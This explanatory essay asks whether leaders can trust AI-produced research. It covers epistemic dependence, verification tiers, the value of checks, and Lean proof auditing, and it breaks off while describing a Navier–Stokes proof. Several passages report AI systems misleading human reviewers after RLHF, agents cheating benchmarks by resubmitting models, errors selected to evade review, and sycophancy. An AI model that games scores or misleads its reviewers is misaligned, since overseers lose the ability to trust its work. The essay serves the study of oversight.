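# Whether leaders can trust AI-produced research: verification, delegation and the limits of human judgement

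## The problem of acting on research you cannot check

Leaders of governments, companies and laboratories have to decide when to act on research produced by artificial intelligence (AI) that they cannot check themselves. AI systems now write proofs, analyse data, make forecasts and draft policy advice, often faster than a specialist can read the output, and the person who decides whether to act on it is usually not a specialist. The subject draws on epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge), computer science and the study of how institutions use experts.

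Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading, and a health minister's department has used an AI system to study whether to fit air filters in every school before winter. The system took an hour to produce a 140-page analysis, which recommends fitting the filters because it estimates they would cut infections among pupils by a quarter over two winters. The minister has to commit the money this month, but her own scientists would need until spring to redo the analysis. She will not know whether the estimate was right for at least two years, and she may never know, because nobody will have seen the same two winters without filters.

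The filter analysis is an AI-produced result, meaning a proof, analysis, forecast or recommendation for which an AI system did the main reasoning. The minister is the decision-maker, the person or body that must act on a result and answer for the action, usually without expertise in its subject. Verification is any procedure that gives evidence, beyond the producer's own word, that the result is correct. Rerunning the code on the original data counts as verification, but getting a second, more confident summary from the same system does not. Deference means acting on a system's conclusion because the system reached it, without checking the reasons. One can rely on an expert without deferring, a distinction that *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) draws for human experts. For instance, the minister might use the analysis to find considerations she had missed and then make up her own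 mind.

### What AI research can now do

In *Research with AI Agents* (September 2026), Lotz and Wenzel, two researchers at a German institute for digital medicine, describe literature search, data analysis and programming as work that scientists can already delegate, with results in minutes instead of days. They argue that the bottleneck has moved to checking. They add that only people who can check a result can bear responsibility for it, a point directly relevant to ministers.

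In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to scientific judgement. It gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. Contestants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on a single graphics chip, for at most 40 hours of chip time per contestant. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach a comparable score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months.

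The minister should not read too much into this, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify, with a score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, kept only about half of its efficiency, though with four problems the drop could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human contestants began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that variation. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. School filters come with no scoring rule, and the minister needs to know whether an estimated effect is more than noise.

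### Reasons that somebody else holds

This dependence is older than computers. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig observed that he believed many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. A layperson in this position has not done the relevant inquiry, lacks the competence to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the belief can still be rational, because the layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself; they only support the view that the expert knows what he is talking about. But if they were not enough, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, which Hardwig finds absurd.

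Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal that a responsible person thinks for herself. Someone who did so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. He also argues that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to him. She may raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good. The exceptions are when the expert may be lying, have a stake in the answer or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

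Scientists spend most of their working lives in the same position as the minister. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and teams in five places then narrowed 300,000 interesting events down to the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole can know them.

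Public officials are just as dependent on experts. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that they cannot master every field they make decisions about, and that deferring to experts is also a problem because it tends to close the debate.

Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who possesses the evidence. In the physics case, the physicists possess it collectively. AI makes this condition harder to meet. The chain in the school filters case may end with a machine, without any person having gone through the reasoning.

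### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Hardwig says little about how a layperson can get good reasons to trust one expert over another, and concedes that she will catch only the more obvious quacks. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) addresses this question through a novice faced with two supposed experts who disagree. She has no usable opinion of her own and no time to become an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might have: the arguments the two offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

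Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because much of any expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can assess. But a novice can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never answers, that is some sign that the first has greater expertise, even to a listener who cannot judge any of the rebuttals. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because people can be coached to give them.

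On agreement Goldman has a small piece of mathematics. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. How far X's belief should move the novice depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

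Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X is then four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false, so a novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident once X accepts it. If Y is equally good and works independently, Y's agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1 and her confidence to about 94%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would agree whether X was right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for a follower who agrees with X only some of the time, if he is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, and even a thousand such followers add nothing to the evidence X provides.

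In *When experts disagree*, David Coady denies that this holds in general. He thinks the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and the examples are unpersuasive. There seems to be room for doubt, since a disciple may have chosen his guru carefully, in which case his allegiance is some evidence that the guru is good.

Appraisals by third parties include degrees, licences and professional ratings. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because those who award a credential certify that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental, so the worry about independence applies here too. Specialists' appraisals are also noisy. The AI company Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on the better proposal, and still estimates that human researchers match its labels only 77% of the time.

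Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to see.

That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best source. Novices can use it even if they couldn't judge an expert's answers when they were given, because statements can become checkable later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things evidently has some way of knowing them. The minister's own question becomes checkable two years after she has to answer it, so any track record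 she uses must come from other questions, and she has to judge whether they were similar enough.

### When the expert is an AI system

Goldman's novice can listen to two experts argue, but a minister may have fifty AI-produced analyses by lunchtime and no rival expert to challenge any of them. Lotz and Wenzel make a similar point about literature searches, where ten minutes with an AI system yields 10 to 50 references that someone still has to read. AI has also made polished writing easy to produce. When every analysis answers every objection fluently, readers can no longer use fluency to judge who knows the subject.

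Running the same model a hundred times is not the same as consulting a hundred experts. Because there is some randomness in how a model generates text, a second run may catch a slip that the first made by chance. But it is likely to repeat an error that comes from the training data, and by Goldman's reckoning its agreement is then worth little or nothing. Coady's objection that disciples can choose their guru does little to change this, since copies of a model make no such choice.

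A human adviser who misleads a minister can lose a job or a reputation. An AI system has no career at stake, so that threat cannot deter it from misleading her, but it is also under no career pressure to favour an answer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of such systems. However, the company that sells the system has customers to please, and the officials who wrote the question may have wanted a particular answer. The minister should still ask about the interests of the company and the officials.

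In one respect she is far better off than Goldman's novice, because she can ask an AI system the same question two hundred times in different words, or have it redo the whole study on the assumption that pupils keep the windows open. No epidemiologist would put up with that. She can also set it examinations. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem, which would have been too expensive with people, at $9,123 a run. But as Lotz and Wenzel point out, the explanations a model generates do not reliably reflect how it arrived at an output, so she should treat its answers as further material to test. They also compare AI agents with laboratory analysers. A laboratory validates an analyser once against reference standards and then trusts it, because the task never changes, whereas an agent doing research gets a different task each time.

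### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when she is right to treat it as better placed than herself to find the truth in some domain. Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, which makes authority relative to the person, so a system could be an authority for the minister but not for a virologist. Philosophers have recently disputed whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities at all.

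Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems can be authorities, and Lange agrees. On their view, a system must be reliable and in a superior position, but it does not need beliefs or any intention to communicate. Lange says that if a theory of authority requires beliefs, this counts against the theory, since AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. That argument needs more support, because an opponent will answer that people merely treat these systems as authorities, perhaps out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

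Two papers raise more fundamental objections. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, holds that large language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies them expertise because expertise requires understanding, though it allows that a person and an AI system working together might qualify. Mizrahi's argument seems to prove too much if it is meant to rule out trust, since people rightly believe thermometers, which cannot be held accountable either. But they believe them because somebody calibrated the instrument and would answer for a bad one, so the trust still depends on human accountability. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, take roughly this position. They say that the comparison with human experts was meant to show only that AI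 can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and that the categories of instrument and expert need not exclude each other. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds a condition that a department could apply, which is that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do.

An institution may need more than reliability. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliably transmitting truths from having a reflective understanding of why they are true, and holds that both are necessary. A minister who had only a dependable system would have the truths but could not explain to parliament why the filters were worth the money.

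Suppose that a system does qualify. How much should its output count? One answer, preemptionism, is that it should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument is from accuracy. Imagine a run of yes-or-no questions on which the system is right nine times in ten and the minister six times in ten, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the system is right about 86% of the time, so a minister who sides with herself will usually lose. Lange rejects the conclusion all the same. Averages do not cover the case where the user knows something that the system did not take into account (that the only filter supplier has just gone bankrupt, say), and a user who has discarded her own reasons can no longer notice. On his alternative, the output is a strong reason that she weighs with her others. By default she defers, but she withholds or revisits deference under any of four conditions:

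- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange concedes that few current systems will easily meet his standard. Those that come close are narrow, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. The school filters case fails the first condition, because nobody has validated any system on the spread of a virus that is a few months old. By Lange's rule, the minister should not simply defer to the AI, but she still has to decide about the money this month.

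## What makes a result easy or hard to check

The minister's staff could check parts of the filter analysis in a few hours. For example, they could rerun the code that adds up the cost of the filters and compare the totals. But nobody can check the central claim, that filters would cut infections by a quarter over two winters, until those winters have passed.

A result is easier to check if people agree beforehand on what would count as correct. The cost of school filters has one correct total, but "infections" could mean positive tests, days off school or antibodies in the blood, and filters might do well by one measure and badly by another. Checking is also easier when tests are quick and cheap. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a program runs, and can try again a hundred times in an afternoon. A trial of school filters takes a winter and probably hundreds of schools, and may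 be inconclusive if there is little illness that year.

Some trials are too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute for colleagues, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is the direct way to learn whether it works, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Sometimes there are steps in between. For example, a company training an AI system to trade can start with pretend money and move to real money later.

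Finally, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Proofs can also be easier to check than to find, but *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of AI models solving competition mathematics, warns that this advantage covers only the verdict of correct or incorrect. A grader who could not have solved the problem may spot a gap in a proof without knowing whether it is trivial or fatal. The minister's advisers would be in the same position if they found a mistake on page 90 and could not tell whether it lowered the estimate from 25% to 24% or to zero.

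### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sort research tasks by how well people can judge the output. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Their examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Their examples are identifying objects in images and deciding what a research paper implies.

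A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people easily recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term hard-to-supervise for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A department can hire more reviewers so that scattered mistakes cancel out, but this does not work if the reviewers all err in the same direction. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, and a larger panel of them would have believed in it too. Physicists gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

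The paper is about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but its categories apply more widely. It also points out that work which looks crisp is full of judgement calls. It is easy to check whether the code behind the filter analysis runs, but the AI system that wrote it also had to assume how long classrooms keep their windows open and judge which past outbreak the new virus most resembles. A successful run is no evidence that it chose well.

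### A ranking of checks

Other checks may do better where people judge badly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available for AI research in eight tiers, by soundness and by how hard it is for the system under test to pass without being right. A quick automatic test therefore ranks above a slow reading by an expert. The last column of the table below gives the main thing that can still be wrong after a result passes each check.

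| Tier | Check | Typical field | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier, a program that checks every step of a proof | Theorem proving | The formal statement may not match the claim people care about |
| II | Executable tests | Programming, fitting equations to data | A right number can come from a wrong mechanism |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories | The measurement does not test the explanation that comes with it |
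| IV | Citations and sources | Literature reviews | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| V | Proxy scores, including models trained as verifiers | Systems that rerun experiments to raise a score | The system may have learned to exploit the score |
| VI | Expert judgement | Joint work by people and AI | A persuasive output can mislead the expert |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or logs of their actions | Teams of agents | Agents can share an error, and a complete log may record wrong steps |
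| VIII | The model's own opinion | AI models grading AI output | Models favour long answers and their own answers |

The ranking of tier V is debatable. Developers often train its verifier models on human ratings, and models trained this way inherit the raters' blind spots. It is then unclear why they should rank above a good expert who has time to think. The top of the table is easier to justify, because a proof checker costs little to run and fluent writing cannot make it accept an invalid step.

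Each claim has its own tier, so one analysis can span several. In the filter analysis, the cost total is at tier II, the summary of earlier studies at tier IV and the advice to buy at tier VI at best. Ding and colleagues warn that readers trust the other claims more because of the best-checked one. They also describe claims that cannot be checked in time, such as an AI system's prediction of how a clinical trial will turn out. A reader can confirm that the reasoning is coherent and the sources exist, but cannot check the prediction itself until the trial is done. The same is true of the estimate that filters cut infections by a quarter, which cannot be checked in time either.

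Ding and colleagues also audited 24 research systems, most of them built on large language models. The makers of 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (which fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (which record what it did) that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for verifying that a finding was new. Nine of the systems used their results to decide on their next step, but an outside measurement steered the work in only one of those, a materials laboratory from 2020 that used no language model.

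These percentages are rough. One person classified all 24 systems from the full papers, and a second person classified ten of them again from the abstracts alone. The two agreed 90% of the time on what the makers had released, 60% on novelty checks, 60% on whether a paper disclosed how it selected its results, and 50% on how autonomous a system was. The gap between code and seeds is therefore fairly reliable, but the novelty figure is only indicative. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs, so 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems whose code an outsider could use.

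### What a passed check is worth

Three numbers decide how much a decision-maker learns when a result passes a check. Let p be the share of results that are correct before any check, a the share of correct results that pass, and d the share of wrong results that the check catches. Then:

P(correct, given that it passed) = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If 800 of 1,000 results are correct (p = 0.8) and a = 0.95, then 760 correct results pass. If d = 0.5, the check catches half of the 200 wrong results and lets 100 through, so 760 of the 860 that pass are correct, or 88%. If d = 0.1, it lets 180 through and the figure falls to 81%. Since 80% were correct before any check, a check this weak adds only about one percentage point, and the stamp on the cover may well make the minister more confident than that justifies.

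The starting share p matters just as much. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used AI-written proofs of research problems, with each proof refereed by two or three mathematicians. Excluding one error-prone system left 16 proofs, of which 3 were correct. With p at 3 in 16, a pass from the check that gave 88% confidence above gives only 30%, and the check would have to catch about 99% of errors for a pass to give 95%. Sixteen proofs are a small sample, and p changes with every new model and every kind of problem, so a department cannot rely on a single estimate.

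A department can estimate a and d by planting errors. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, altered some of the system's ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, so d = 0.44 and a = 0.9. If 80% of all the ratings had been correct, 87% of those the experts approved would have been correct. The experts caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. The weakness of this method is that planted errors may not resemble the ones an AI system makes by itself.

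### Errors selected to get past reviewers

Developers usually train AI assistants to produce outputs that people rate highly. This removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a system gets 20 results in 100 wrong, and reviewers catch nine of the ten blatant mistakes and one of the ten subtle ones, so d is 0.5. If training then removes nine of the blatant mistakes, the system makes only 11 mistakes in 100, but reviewers catch just 17% of them, even though the reviewers are as good as before. With a at 0.95, a result that has passed review is correct 90% of the time, compared with 89% before review.

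Results that pass review become even less reliable if subtle mistakes also become more common. According to *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots that learn from a visual scoring model, a type of error becomes more common when it scores higher on average than the outputs it competes with. Human raters sometimes favour errors in this way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people tend to prefer truthful answers, but sometimes choose a well-written answer that confirms a mistaken belief over one that corrects it. If subtle mistakes doubled in the example above, only 81% of the results that passed review would be correct. *CriticHack* also shows that developers can test for the problem before training, using at most 512 trial runs, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. However, the test requires them to know which outputs are errors, and they don't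 know this when a task is hard to supervise.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) affects people's ability to catch a model's errors. They trained small models against automatic stand-ins for human approval and asked people to judge output from before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each answer about a long text, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. The share of wrong programs that the students caught fell from 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The share of wrong answers that the readers caught fell from 59% to 35% with one scoring model and from 53% to 30% with another. The models had become hardly more accurate, but they were better at inventing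 evidence and at writing programs that passed the few simple tests a reviewer was likely to try.

The size of this effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. The scoring model never saw the text. When they repaired one of the settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming its score. They did not repeat the human reviews, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

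The critics seem to be right about ordinary training on questions with known answers, but the flawed set-up is quite a good model of a hard-to-supervise task. Neither the system nor the grader could determine what was true, so training could only reward answers for sounding right. Officials who rate AI-written memos on the next decade of school health are in much the same position as the grader. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors on such tasks to become harder to spot as training continues. A department's old measurement of d may also become inaccurate. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that an evaluator's error rates may shift as the system it evaluates improves and encounters new situations.

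AI mistakes may also differ from human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to check for it. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes flawed AI proofs that look perfect but contain subtle errors that, once found, turn out to be stupid ones no human would have made. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, he adds that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, a warning sign that is missing from polished AI text.

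These are one mathematician's impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how much such mistakes lower d. But they are worth taking seriously because institutions designed their checks around people. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the example of hospital staff marking the correct limb before surgery, a precaution that exists because people are known to mix up left and right. A department that has spent decades learning how tired or ambitious analysts go wrong has no such experience with AI systems.

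### Research with a measurable goal

Some alignment research is relatively easy to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each already had public benchmarks, which are standard scored tests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

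The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, so there was no point in focusing on a single benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held back one further benchmark without telling them it existed.

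On that hidden benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers were also each given up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports shares of 85% for the AI agents and 20% for the people. The comparison was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. Still, Chen and colleagues could establish all this within days, and nobody had to judge whether a method was clever.

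They could also catch cheating. Another AI model read the records of 1,601 attempts and found that agents had cheated in 39 of them (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that do.

This task was easy to test because the goal was a number, a trial took half an hour, and a failed attempt harmed nobody. People had already used their judgement to choose which faults mattered and which benchmarks represented them, and the result depends on those choices. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The benchmarks are also only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. A fault that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark, and one that appears only after days of independent work would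 need long and expensive trials. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Results that become checkable later

Much of what is hard to check today may become checkable with time. Physicists, for example, eventually rejected the aether. The AI Security Institute note gives the example of a document about a company's culture, which is hard to grade on its own but may eventually affect profits. Likewise, one can judge an idea for making AI more capable by whether it later raises benchmark scores. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes confidence in a proof as accumulating through formal checking, human reconstruction, reuse by others and public correction. A forecaster's accuracy can be judged once the outcomes of enough forecasts are known.

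Research can also improve the checks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) proposes using AI systems for large amounts of testable work on evaluation methods, which people could then apply to questions they cannot judge now. This is probably the best hope for hard-to-supervise tasks, but researchers can test a new method only on questions whose answers somebody knows, and must then trust it on questions where nobody does. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot directly measure how well performance carries over to a task unless they have some way of evaluating that task.

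Relying on later correction works where mistakes can go uncorrected for a while without serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues note that science corrects itself well in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology. Later correction fails when the first serious mistake leaves no chance to recover. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that a very powerful AI system is safe and releases it, people may discover the mistake through a catastrophe.

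It also fails when the outcome never appears, as with the minister's two winters without filters. She can change that by first fitting filters in half of the schools, chosen by lottery. By spring she would be able to compare the two groups without having to trust the AI system, though the other half would have gone a winter without filters.

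## Formal proof, and whether the right statement was proved

Ding and colleagues put formal proof at the top of their ranking because a computer checks every step. If the minister had a formal proof of the filter estimate, she would not have to worry about an invalid step on page 90. She would still need to know exactly what the computer had checked, and in 2026 even mathematicians have argued over that.

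### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Mathlib is its large shared library of definitions and theorems. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) try out their checking tools on the simple claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n.

The author first has to write the statement in Lean, which requires choices that ordinary mathematical prose leaves open. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction among them never goes below 0, so 2 − 5 equals 0. An author who wants −3 has to specify integer subtraction.

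Lean treats a proof as an object that one can build, called a proof term. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof about every natural number is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. One can build such a function by induction, from a proof for 0 and a way of turning a proof for any number into a proof for the next. For example, induction shows that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every natural number n. It is 0 when n is 0, and going from n to n + 1 increases it by 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because either n or n + 1 is even.

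Most people generate proof terms with commands called tactics, which amount to instructions such as "do the algebra", rather than writing the terms by hand. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term against the statement, using only the basic rules of the logic. A bug in a tactic or a bad guess by the AI system that chose it can make this check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass.

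When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. But an author can leave a gap in a proof, marked with the keyword "sorry", and Lean will still compile the file, with a warning. An author can also add new axioms, and anything can be proved from an axiom that contradicts the others. Eigner and colleagues therefore count a result as proved only if it contains no "sorry" and depends on nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

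Running the Lean check takes no mathematical skill. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can do it, so nobody has to take an AI company's word for the mathematics. Lean catches almost all invalid steps, so for those errors d, in the formula for what a passed check is worth, is close to 1. But Lean can't detect that a valid proof proves the wrong statement, so for that error d is 0.

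### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things in every check. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is what the tool reports. In the filter analysis, the claim is that filters would cut infections by a quarter, the artefact is the script that calculates the reduction, and the verdict is the 25% it prints.

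A good tool rules out errors in getting from the artefact to the verdict, such as a miscalculation by the software, but no tool rules out errors in getting from the claim to the artefact. For example, if the script left out the primary schools, the 25% would be correct but would answer a different question.

Eigner and colleagues show how easily this happens with the claim that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37 and true if he was rounding. Their system split the claim into these two readings before running any tool. In a run that took 19 seconds, Lean then refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but it could not be used to determine which the author had meant.

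They propose an audit of whether each artefact matches its claim. The auditor may be an AI system, but it sees only the source, the final artefacts and a fixed record of what needs checking, so the builder's explanations cannot sway it. It works through nine steps:

1. Take the fixed record, which quotes each claim in the author's own words and lists every reading of an ambiguous phrase.
2. Extract the claims from the source again.
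3. Work out which artefact checks which claim, and how.
4. Run mechanical checks, such as searching a proof for "sorry" and extra axioms.
5. Translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language.
6. Change one assumption, constant or data point at a time and rerun the check. If the check still passes where the change ought to matter, the proof or script never used that item.
7. Compare the results of step 3 with the builder's own account of what each artefact checks.
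8. Log every mismatch and how serious it is.
9. Propose a verdict on each claim.

The table lists the five possible verdicts, from worst to best. If several apply, the worst one counts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something other than the claim |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the two match, for instance because the claim is ambiguous |
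| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's |
| Faithful | The audit found no difference |

A valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than a failed proof, because readers can see that a failed proof has failed but would take the valid one as an answer to their question.

A person decides at four points. Before the run, she states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation the system must not choose for itself. After the tools have run, she reviews the interpretations the system chose. After the audit, she decides how to handle each mismatch. She can order another attempt, accept the mismatch and label it, change the claim openly, or stop. At the end, she accepts or rejects the verdicts. The minister's officials would be most useful at the beginning, because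 somebody has to define "infections" before a system picks whichever interpretation is easier to confirm.

The checklist is sensible but untested. Eigner and colleagues ran their tools on two small claims and did not run the audit on either. The same AI model wrote the input for every tool and translated it back into English, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. The researchers have not measured how many mismatches their method catches or what a careful human reader would find without it.

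### A wrong argument and a valid proof

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that needs only school algebra. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

They wrote a deliberately bad proof, in which they factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative for these values of x. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the value of p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles.

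It found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The square cannot be negative, and x + 1 cannot be negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem follows. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but anyone who took that as a check of the written argument would have believed a proof with two mistakes in it.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this is likely to happen. An AI system that has to produce a Lean proof will revise its attempt until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process checks whether the reasoning still matches the original. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The repair may help an author who wants to prove the theorem, but a referee still won't know whether the author's own reasoning holds.

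Eigner and colleagues call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes exactly what the author claimed, with the same objects, conditions and quantities, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's argument. A faithful statement is enough for people who only want to use a theorem, but anyone who wants to learn from the proof or reuse its parts also needs a faithful argument.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

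The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that a smooth flow can break down in finite time by developing a singularity, a point where some quantity grows without limit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

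OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first one started, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours on the Lean version.

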